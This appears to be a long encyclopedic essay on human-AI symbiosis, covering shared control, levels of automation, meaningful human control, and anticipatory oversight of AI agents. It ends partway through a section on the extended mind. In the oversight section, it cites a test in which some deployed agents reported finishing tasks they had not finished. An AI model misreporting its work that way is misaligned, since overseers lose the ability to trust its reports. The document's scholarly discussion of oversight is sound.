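# Design Principles for Human-AI Symbiosis in Autonomous Systems

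## What human-AI symbiosis means and how people share work with autonomous systems

Human-AI symbiosis is a close working partnership between a person and a machine in which each supplies what the other lacks. Today the idea applies mainly to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and software agents that write code. Most of these systems still work alongside people, as when a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a programmer reads an agent's code before anyone runs it. Design principles for such systems are recommendations for building them so that the person and the machine do better together than apart.

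Designers draw on three groups of methods. In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same controls at the same time. In human oversight, a person monitors an AI system and intervenes to reduce the harm it may do. Interaction design covers what the machine displays, when it asks questions and how a person instructs it. A robot arm on a wheelchair can illustrate all three. Its user has little strength in her hands, steers the arm with a small joystick, and wants to pick up a cup of tea.

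### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce unless a wasp pollinates it, and the wasp, whose larva lives and feeds inside the fig. He hoped to couple human brains and computers about that tightly. Few pairs of person and machine meet the biological standard, since most people can manage without the machine, though a wheelchair user comes closer than an office worker does.

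Licklider based his case for the partnership first on his own working habits, which he tried to record in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems because the clerical work was feasible. Licklider acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate and hoped he was untypical. His record gives an idea of how much drudgery a machine might take over, but it isn't evidence that a person relieved of that drudgery would think any better.

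Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from it. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations for which the computer had no routine. Licklider warned that the probabilities of many such events often add up to a sum too large to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. Where the statistics allowed, it would also make elementary evaluations of proposed actions. In the cup example, the user decides that she wants tea and which cup to take, and the arm's software works out the joint angles and the grip. If somebody has left a spoon sticking out of the cup, she has to deal with it. Licklider thought that in many operations the two contributions would blend so completely that nobody could easily separate them.

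Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man" after a phrase of J. D. North's, the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends their reach or senses. A wheelchair-mounted robotic arm that moves one joint for each push of the joystick is one example. In the second, which he called "semi-automatic", engineers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. Suppose the arm was meant to fetch cups on its own, but its camera cannot see glass, so the user has to help it by tapping the outline of every tumbler on a screen. Leftover jobs like this are the starting point of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later called the ironies of automation.

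Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking, but cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He promised only that the partnership would outdo a person working alone, which was the natural comparison in 1960. Once a machine can do the whole job, the partnership should meet a harder test, synergy, which means doing better than either the person or the machine alone. A pair can outdo the person without outdoing the machine, so a design that made sense while the person was adding something may stop making sense when she no longer does.

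Writers have since used "symbiosis" in several senses. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) contrasts Licklider's view of the computer as a colleague with that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw it as a tool and whose 1962 report was about augmenting human intellect. Tong finds that some current authors use "symbiotic" and "augmented" intelligence interchangeably, while others reserve "symbiotic" for systems in which person and machine adapt to each other. Tong also describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, which goes further than the 1960 text does. Licklider wanted a close partnership between different kinds of partner, but he had people set the goals "at least in the early years" and gave the computer a clearly secondary status in diagnosis and in recognising patterns.

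### Sharing, trading and supervising

Licklider observed that people give computers steps to follow in order, but give each other goals. People can give an autonomous system something closer to a goal, which raises the practical question of who operates the controls and when.

The basic terms, shared and traded control, come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their robot arms. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

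With shared control, the user pushes the joystick toward the cup. The software uses the first part of the movement to estimate that she is heading for the cup rather than the sugar bowl beside it, a step engineers call intent inference. It then adds a correction, and the robot's hand follows a mixture of the two commands. A rule called arbitration sets the proportions. With traded control, she steers the hand to within a few centimetres of the cup, presses a button and lets go of the joystick. The arm grasps and lifts the cup, and then she takes over again.

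*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) criticises the loose use of "shared control" for almost any machine that still needs a person. It points to a stricter definition, in which the person and the machine must sense and act together on a task that either could do alone in the right conditions. A beep when the hand nears the edge of the table does not qualify, because the user alone decides how to respond. The electronics that steady the motors many times a second do not qualify either, because no person could do that job. Military aircraft too unstable to fly without a computer are also excluded, because the pilot and computer act at the same time but on different tasks.

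One machine can combine both forms. As de Winter and colleagues note, a driver may share the steering with the car, feeling its guiding force in the steering wheel, while adaptive cruise control controls the speed. The wheelchair user might likewise share control of the hand's direction and trade control of its grip. A designer has to choose between sharing and trading for each control.

Supervisory control describes the longer relationship around such exchanges. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, explain it by analogy with a boss and staff: the supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.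 More generally, the supervisor's work has five functions, which Sheridan had already set out:

- **Plan.** The user decides that she wants the blue cup and that the arm must keep it upright, because it is full.
- **Instruct.** She taps the blue cup on a screen.
- **Monitor.** She watches the hand approach and perhaps slows it down a little.
- **Intervene.** The hand drifts toward a vase, so she stops it and takes the joystick.
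- **Learn.** Next time she puts the cup down well away from the vase.

The functions operate on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments take moments, while learning feeds back into planning over a much longer period. A study that measures only how quickly the user presses the stop button omits most of what the user does.

Sheridan and Hennessy also separate a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and corrects its own actions, so an arm with a camera follows the cup if somebody nudges it. In the broad sense, the computer may translate a command into detailed movements without checking the result. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who may learn which kind of arm she has only when the cup moves and the hand misses it. On their account, a good system would give her only the information a decision needs, in the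 most understandable form. It would also alert her to failures and suggest possible actions or describe the probable consequences.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe the same arrangements by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts and senses the result. The positions are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

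With a human in the loop, a robotic arm proposes a grasp and waits for the user's approval before acting. With a human on the loop, the arm goes ahead while the user watches, and it will fetch even the wrong object unless she presses a stop button. A human over the loop sets limits beforehand and reviews the results later, without watching each grasp. For example, a carer might forbid the arm to lift anything near the user's face and read its log in the evening. Writers don't use the last two terms consistently, and some say "over" where others say "on".

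These labels describe a person's position in the process, but not how much that person can influence it. A user who approves fifty grasps a day is in the loop whether they study each one or approve them all without looking. This is partly why philosophers have proposed the more demanding standard of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a responsible person.

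Two other uses of the phrase cause confusion. In machine learning, Tong uses "human in the loop" for people who evaluate and improve a model by giving feedback, for example by labelling difficult images of cups. Such a person may have no say over what the arm does in a particular kitchen. Psychologists who study automation say that somebody is "out of the loop" when she no longer steers and is losing track of events. This can happen to a supervisor whose job description puts her on the loop.

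### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 undersea report is best known for its ten-level scale, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At the time, no robot could do a complex underwater job unaided. At level 1, the person makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, which moves the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop." At level 7, the computer does the job and then reports, and at level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

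Drivers are more likely to know the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explains in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the most important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the driver must keep watching the road, however much the car is doing. From Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must be able to reach safety without that person's help.

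Such scales are useful for classifying machines, and Wendling defends them by arguing that people could hardly debate driving automation without one. Problems arise when a designer treats a machine's number on the scale as a description of how the work gets done.

A single level of automation has to cover several jobs at once. The wheelchair arm might find cups in its camera image with no human help, ask for approval of a grasp, and leave it entirely to the user whether to have tea. An average of those levels would not describe any arm that could be built. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gives each its own level.

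The automation level can also stay the same even when the person's activity changes substantially. Wendling classes General Motors' Super Cruise as Level 2 although the driver's hands are off the wheel, because she must still watch the road. A car that requires her to steer along with it can also be Level 2. A small change in how the work is divided can still change the level. When a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car, the car counts as Level 3 if someone in a remote centre steers it around with a joystick, and as Level 4 if that person only sends instructions for the car to carry out.

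People's actual behaviour can also differ from their assigned role. The standard defines each party's role by what the design expects. SAE International specifies that a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". That is sensible for a standard, which has to classify a car before anyone drives it, but the level therefore doesn't show whether people do their part. Marketing widens this gap. Wendling insisted in 2021 that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", but Huang (2026) reported in August, in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, that carmakers now concentrate on such systems, which mimic Level 3 performance. Drivers of these cars still have Level 2 duties.

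A single line also implies that more automation means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose framework Tong reviews, puts the two on separate axes, so a system can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, focuses and steadies the picture automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of it. A robotic arm could keep the cup level and filter out the user's tremor while she steers it and chooses where it stops. The ten-step scale has no obvious place for that arm, or for shared control in general, because its steps describe who decides and who approves, while in shared control the person and the system act at the same time.

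Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### What counts as a design principle

A level describes how work is divided between a person and a system, but a designer also needs to know how that division will affect the people involved. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they cautioned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The user who once steered the arm now watches it, which is a different job with different ways to fail. Researchers dispute whether levels help predict how well she will do that job. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning consider the evidence for complex workplaces and call the model's predictive value questionable.

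A useful design principle recommends a feature, predicts its effect on people and can be wrong. "Keep humans in control" names no feature, and "Build the arm at level 5" roughly names one but predicts no effect. A principle that meets all three conditions is that an arm whose help weakens when the user pushes against it will let her correct a wrong guess faster than an arm that helps at constant strength. An engineer can test this by building both arms, putting the sugar bowl next to the cup and timing the corrections. The weakening help might make no difference, or it might speed up the corrections but spill more tea. Even a clear win in the laboratory would not show what happens in a kitchen after six months, and Sheridan and Hennessy held that principles of supervisory control must ultimately be proven in real systems.

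One might also hold that the arm's user should choose the cup even if the software would guess her choice correctly every time. Timing the task cannot refute this view, and the view may be a good reason to reject a design. But it does not settle whether she should choose with a joystick, a tap on a screen or a veto, and any of these could fail to give her the choice in practice.

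## Philosophical accounts of control and responsibility

Philosophers who write about autonomous systems mostly ask how much control people must have to be fairly held responsible for what a machine does. If a wheelchair user steers her robotic arm into a vase, she broke it. But if the arm has learned over several months to save time by swinging low across the table, and it hits the vase while reaching for a cup, neither she nor the engineers chose that path.

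### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that keep learning in use can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He held that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

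Sometimes nobody is at fault for an accident, and society absorbs the loss. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the rover falls into a hole. Matthias then supposed that the rover steers itself and remembers which kinds of ground were hard to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another of his cases, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias did not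 count such errors as defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make them.

He also considered having an expert check every decision. His example was a program that finds lung cancer cells, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. If one were available to check each result, nobody would need the program. Since he thought society would not give up such machines either, he concluded that the gap would widen.

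The inference from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had enough control" is doubtful. A lift maker who knows that one passenger in ten thousand will wait half an hour, and sells the lift anyway, has chosen to accept that wait. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they do not guarantee that errors won't happen. He granted in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but called this a different point. Later philosophers have made this their main point, and look for responsibility in what people decided before the machine acted.

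### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

The leading answer to the gap is the standard of meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats took up the phrase before anyone had worked out what engineers should build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied a theory of such control. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, and that even real influence over a system is not enough if the person misjudges what it can do or cannot respond properly in the circumstances.

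Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of human responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in the brain and in upbringing. What matters is "guidance control", which a person has when the process that leads to the action meets two conditions:

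- **It responds to reasons.** Given a strong reason to act differently, the process would usually recognise it and produce a different action. A man with a severe fear of open spaces sees somebody lying hurt in the street, knows he should help and cannot make himself go out. He fails this condition.
- **It is the person's own.** A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but somebody else put the process there. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot blame the coin.

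Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed treating an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, much as a coin is part of how someone decides by tossing it. On this view, the people and the machine must together meet each of the two conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition they call **tracking**, under which the system's behaviour must change with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and with the facts that bear on those reasons. To make this condition precise, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. A viewer might switch on a tennis final during a rain break, mistake a repeat of last year's match for the live one, and conclude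 that Federer has won. Play then resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but on Nozick's account she does not know that he won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

Machines can be right in the same accidental way. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had been taken in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a robotic arm that finds cups by looking for saucers would work well until someone put a saucer under a sugar bowl. A high score on typical cases is therefore poor evidence of tracking. A tester has to change the feature that should matter while keeping the rest fixed, then keep that feature fixed while changing the rest.

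Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

The ownership condition becomes **tracing**. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this reasoning from one person's earlier choices to those of designers, inspectors and managers. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

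The most useful part of the condition for a designer is that one person must have both kinds of understanding. In one of the paper's military examples, they are split between programmers, who know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders, who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes the same split in partly automated cars. The manufacturer knows where the software fails and passes responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it but overestimates both the car and her own ability to take over.

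In the Mars rover case, tracing requires that somebody understood that such rovers sometimes fall into holes and accepted having to answer for sending one, but not that anyone foresaw this fall. If no such person exists, the gap remains, and the remedy under the theory is to change the design, the training or the institution until one does. Control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is culpable.

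### Which reasons a system should follow

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons a system must respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio considered this question for dual-mode cars, which either a person or software can drive. Traffic psychologists commonly divide driving into strategic choices such as the destination, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as braking. On that scheme, someone who only picks the destination might count as controlling the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found this too loose and proposed ordering people's reasons by how close they are to the action. Suppose a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She wants to get home so that she can have an early night and work well the next day. Her intention to leave the motorway is a proximal reason, and her plans for the evening and for work are increasingly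 distal ones.

A car can follow the proximal reasons for each manoeuvre and still miss distal ones, such as its driver's plan for the journey. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly, while its driver's plan was to get home safely rather than quickly. Suppose it takes the fast road over the hills on an icy night and uses every legal gap in the traffic. Each manoeuvre is correct, but the journey is not the one she planned. Testing only the braking would not reveal this failure.

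A car should respond to traffic law and the intentions of the road's designers as well as to the driver's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore argue that human control can increase even while the driver does less. But when a driver's hurry conflicts with a speed limit, how close each reason is to the action does not determine which should take priority.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found a further ambiguity in the requirement that a system track human reasons. These could be motivating reasons, which move people to act, or normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, that belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. Earlier writers had listed intentions and plans, which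 are states of mind. Veluwenkamp argued that systems should track normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind the standard depends on them. People under manipulation still act on beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they do not respond to good reasons. A machine that faithfully carried out somebody's mistakes would also fail to respond to those reasons.

This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal. The driver can be wrong about whether this exit leads home, and also about whether an early night will help her at work. Simple factual errors are easy to design for. If she thinks the lane is clear and the sensors detect a stopped lorry, the car should respond to the lorry. Values are harder. If a car slows down because its driver ought to care more about safety, a designer has to decide whose opinion of what she ought to care about the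 car should follow.

Veluwenkamp also saw a difficulty with his own answer. On many moral theories, the fact that an action would prevent suffering is a reason for everyone. A system that responds to such a fact tracks everybody's reasons, so tracking cannot identify the person in control. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people through their roles. A professor, for example, has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger does not have. They accept that this reply limits the theory to cases where somebody holds a suitable role.

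### Four properties, applied to a delivery robot

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make tracking and tracing usable for engineers. The group, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, developed four properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. The properties therefore rest on argument and professional judgement rather than tests. They can be applied to a robot that carries groceries along pavements while a remote supervisor monitors several robots at once.

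Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which a system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral operating domain, the situations in which it ought to work. A delivery robot may be able to squeeze along a narrow pavement, but ought not to if that forces a wheelchair user into the road. Its makers would have to ask residents, shopkeepers and wheelchair users about such situations, write the limits down and make the robot keep to them. Software can easily keep a robot out of a particular street, but it is much harder to specify when a robot is being a nuisance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral boundaries will stay blurred and that people will have to judge.

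The person and the machine need compatible working models of the task and of each other's limits. The robot may need to register both where a pedestrian is and that the pedestrian is a small child who could turn back suddenly. The supervisor needs to know that the robot's cameras work badly at dusk. The two models also need to match on who is in charge. If the supervisor expects the robot to stop at the kerb by itself, but its software is waiting for her command, the robot may roll into the traffic.

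Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems: a person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. Suppose a supervisor has a stop button for each of 20 robots, but the video reaches her two seconds late. She has the authority to prevent a collision that develops in one second, but not the ability, so the company cannot fairly make her responsible for it. The company could slow the robots down, have them stop by themselves, or accept the responsibility itself. The paper specifically warns against using the human as a scapegoat.

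People's decisions and the machine's actions should be linked in two directions. The forward link is that a manager who raises the robots' top speed should know at the time that she will have to answer for the effects. The backward link is that after a robot has hit somebody's ankle, an investigator should be able to find out who raised the limit and why. The company would need to keep records of its staff's decisions as well as the robot's movements.

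Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but do not think that together they guarantee it. They also treat the properties as matters of degree and leave open how much of each is enough. The rule about ability is the most immediately useful of the four, because a designer can sometimes apply it by measuring delays. For example, a designer who knows the video delay can tell, before anyone builds a robot, that the supervisor can't be relied on to prevent fast collisions.

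### Setting the terms in advance

Software agents may take too many small actions for anyone to watch usefully, whereas a remote supervisor can watch a robot approach a kerb. The main example in Baum and colleagues is a secretary agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 and she takes a minute to approve each, she spends 40 minutes of every hour on approvals and might as well do much of the work herself. Matthias had made the same point about the pathologist.

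A person who approves every action could also miss the problem. In the example, the agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The group leader cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal. She could find it by checking the totals afterwards, but by then the students would have gone without supervision.

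Baum and colleagues therefore propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent acts, then inspects the results and revises the terms. Good managers already delegate like this. A human assistant, however, picks up unwritten priorities from colleagues and can talk them over, and nobody can rely on an AI agent to do so. The group leader has to put her priorities into a document, which they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the secretary agent might look like this:

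- **Purposes:** keep the correspondence moving, and put students before journalists when time is short.
- **Limits of authority:** the agent may decline press requests but may not send out unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations:** mentoring, confidentiality and the group's reputation matter in cases that no rule covers.
- **Triggers for asking:** the agent must consult her when it is unsure, when the stakes are high, or when its refusals start to cluster on one group of people.

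Rules alone would not be enough, because a new fact can overturn a sensible default. The agent may normally decline an unsolicited press request, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. Nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, so the group leader repeats a cycle of specifying, running, inspecting and revising. In terms of Sheridan's five functions, most of her effort moves from monitoring to planning, instructing and learning.

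The argument about lost time counts against approving every decision, but not against approving some. Baum and colleagues accept this, since the triggers bring the group leader back in for selected decisions. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people can choose good triggers and how much they can inspect before their attention fails. They also acknowledge the limits of current technology, citing a test in which some deployed agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They argue that high-risk deployments should wait if developers cannot yet meet the paper's requirements.

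The scheme can break down in four ways, and each points to someone who must answer for it.

| Failure | What it would look like with the secretary agent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentions mentoring | The group leader |
| Translation | The agenda mentions mentoring, but the software cannot put it into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction and acts against it | The provider |
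| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda | The group leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

In the remaining case, nothing broke down. The agenda was sensible, the group leader inspected the record conscientiously, and a confidential draft still leaked in a way that nobody had seen before. Baum and colleagues hold that she remains answerable, a position they call strict moral answerability. The collaborator whose work leaked may demand an account, and the group leader owes one even though she did nothing wrong. She may justify what happened by showing that there was no fault, or excuse it by admitting a shortcoming and explaining why blaming her would be unfair. Blame comes into question only if she can do neither.

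The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. This suggests an objection, because an unforeseeable leak offered no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's earlier reply that the group leader did have an opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. This is a good reason for her to explain her precautions, but it is less clear that it makes her answerable for a leak that no reasonable precaution would have covered.

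Matthias had used "responsible" in two senses, for a person who should be able to explain herself and for a person who rightly attracts reactions such as resentment. Strict answerability closes the gap in the first sense only. It leaves some harms for which nobody deserves blame, and does not settle who should pay compensation. It can also make several people answerable at once. The provider and the group leader may each owe a full account of the same leak, because an answer from one does not excuse the other from answering.

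### Vagueness, illusion and luck

Critics have long complained that meaningful human control is too vague to guide system design. Liu and Xu report that it still has no generally accepted definition and describe it as more a philosophy of control than an actionable theory. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that people's reasons sometimes fail to settle what to do, which creates a problem for both tracking and tracing. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between disturbing a school and disturbing a hospital when neither choice is clearly better, and better sensors would not settle the question.

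Defenders reply that the standard becomes specific when applied to a particular machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as scales for comparing designs, and the four properties break the task down further. Researchers have since tried to measure meaningful human control in experiments. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reports significant steps towards applying it to automated driving. Baum and colleagues would have the agenda mark undecided questions as open and the agent hand them to a person.

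The reply partly succeeds. Once a company has decided that its robot must give way to wheelchair users, tracking provides a test the robot can fail. The theory can also rule out an arrangement in which the only people who understand the robot think somebody else is responsible for it. But the company had to make the judgement about wheelchair users itself, and two designs that pass may differ in ways the theory does not address, such as whether the supervisor has a joystick or a stop button.

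A second worry is that all this produces an illusion of control. A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file reports without affecting what its agent does, and legal requirements for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, give it a motive to do so. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and admit that their proposal is open to it. They answer that a genuine agenda includes reasons and that genuine inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions, which gives outsiders a way to recognise oversight theatre, though they do not claim that this prevents it.

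Their definition of tracking suggests a more direct check. The group leader could move student requests to the top of the agenda and see whether the agent declines fewer of them the following week. If nothing changes, the agenda isn't controlling the agent, however complete the paperwork is. If the agent does decline fewer, that would show that it responds to that instruction, but not that anybody reads the record or that the rest of the agenda works.

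The account may seem to blame people for bad luck. Suppose two group leaders write equally careful agendas, but only one has a draft leak. People judge the two differently because of something neither controlled, which philosophers call moral luck. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, and that the leak does not make a careful agenda negligent. The unlucky leader has to explain herself, and a good explanation protects her from blame. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

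This is convincing about blame, but having to explain oneself is also a burden. In practice, people demand explanations after something has gone wrong, so the unlucky leader has to answer an angry collaborator and perhaps a formal inquiry, while the lucky one doesn't have to explain anything. Reviewing both agendas regularly would reduce this difference. As Baum and colleagues acknowledge, an employer or funder can dictate parts of an agenda, so the group leader may have had little say in hers. If her university required the setting that caused the leak, then under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, the collaborator should question the university as well.

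## Philosophical accounts of tools, minds and human autonomy

Other philosophers focus on the person using a device rather than on responsibility. They ask what she notices, what part the device plays in her thinking and how it changes her over time. Their advice is more directly relevant to what engineers build, but they don't all agree.

### Equipment in use and breakdown

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that people understand tools primarily by using them. A carpenter hammering a shelf together attends to the shelf and hardly notices the hammer. No amount of looking at the hammer would show her what it is as a tool. Heidegger called the way a tool exists for its user "readiness-to-hand" and contrasted it with "presence-at-hand", the way an object exists for somebody who merely looks at it.

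Heidegger described three ways in which equipment can force itself on a person's attention. For the wheelchair user and her robotic arm, they might look like this:

- **Conspicuous:** the gripper jams, and she has to look at the gripper itself.
- **Obtrusive:** the battery pack is missing, so the rest of the arm sits there uselessly.
- **Obstinate:** the arm works, but somebody has parked it between her and the table.

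Heidegger thought that when a tool fails, its user suddenly sees what the tool was for and what else it depended on.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, brought these ideas into computing in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Winograd and Flores (1986) called the interruptions "breakdowns" and valued them for revealing to people their own practices and equipment. Their main advice, quoted in a review by Claire O'Malley of the Open University, was that designers should understand how a tool becomes ready-to-hand and anticipate its breakdowns. They also warned that a machine with a limited imitation of human abilities would break down in irregular and incomprehensible ways. For example, a user can learn how an arm that obeys five fixed commands fails, but she may be unable to work out why an arm that appears to understand ordinary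 speech brought the wrong cup.

Winograd and Flores wrongly saw little future in machine translation or in computers that understand ordinary language. Their warning about breakdowns has held up better, because a fluent system can give little sign that it is about to fail.

O'Malley found the book stimulating but disappointing. Its example of good design was the Coordinator, a program for managing conversations at work. She pointed out that it seemed to make users attend to whether they were requesting or promising something, although speakers normally do both without noticing. She concluded that Heidegger offers ways of thinking about design but no theory of it. Inconspicuousness has another problem as a design goal, because a steering aid that has silently switched itself off also goes unnoticed.

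### Relations between people and technology

The American philosopher Don Ihde allowed for more kinds of use than the carpenter's. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990) he distinguished four relations between people and devices, and the robotic arm can enter all of them:

- **Embodiment:** a person perceives or acts through the device, as with spectacles. The user feels the edge of the table through the joystick.
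- **Hermeneutic:** she reads the device to learn about the world, as with a thermometer. A screen shows how far the hand is from the cup.
- **Alterity:** she deals with the device as if it were another party, as at a cash machine. She asks for the cup and waits for a reply.
- **Background:** the device works without her attention, as central heating does. Software steadies the arm's motors.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed Ihde's approach and added closer relations between people and technology, such as those with implants. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, summarise his central idea as mediation, meaning that a technology affects both how people act on the world and how the world appears to them. Verbeek's best-known example is ultrasound in pregnancy, where a scan can make a fetus appear as a possible patient and its parents as people with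 a decision to make.

Verbeek wanted designers to anticipate such effects and take responsibility for them. If the arm's screen outlines only the objects the arm can lift, its user may gradually stop thinking about the rest of her kitchen. This is hard to predict because it depends on habits she will form only after buying the arm. Designers also cannot tell from the four relations alone which one to build. Feeling the table's edge and reading a distance on a screen might both keep the cup safe, and the designer would have to find out which works better.

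### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a device can be part of a person's thinking. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Turning it by 90 degrees this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when part of it happens outside.

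Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. They held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

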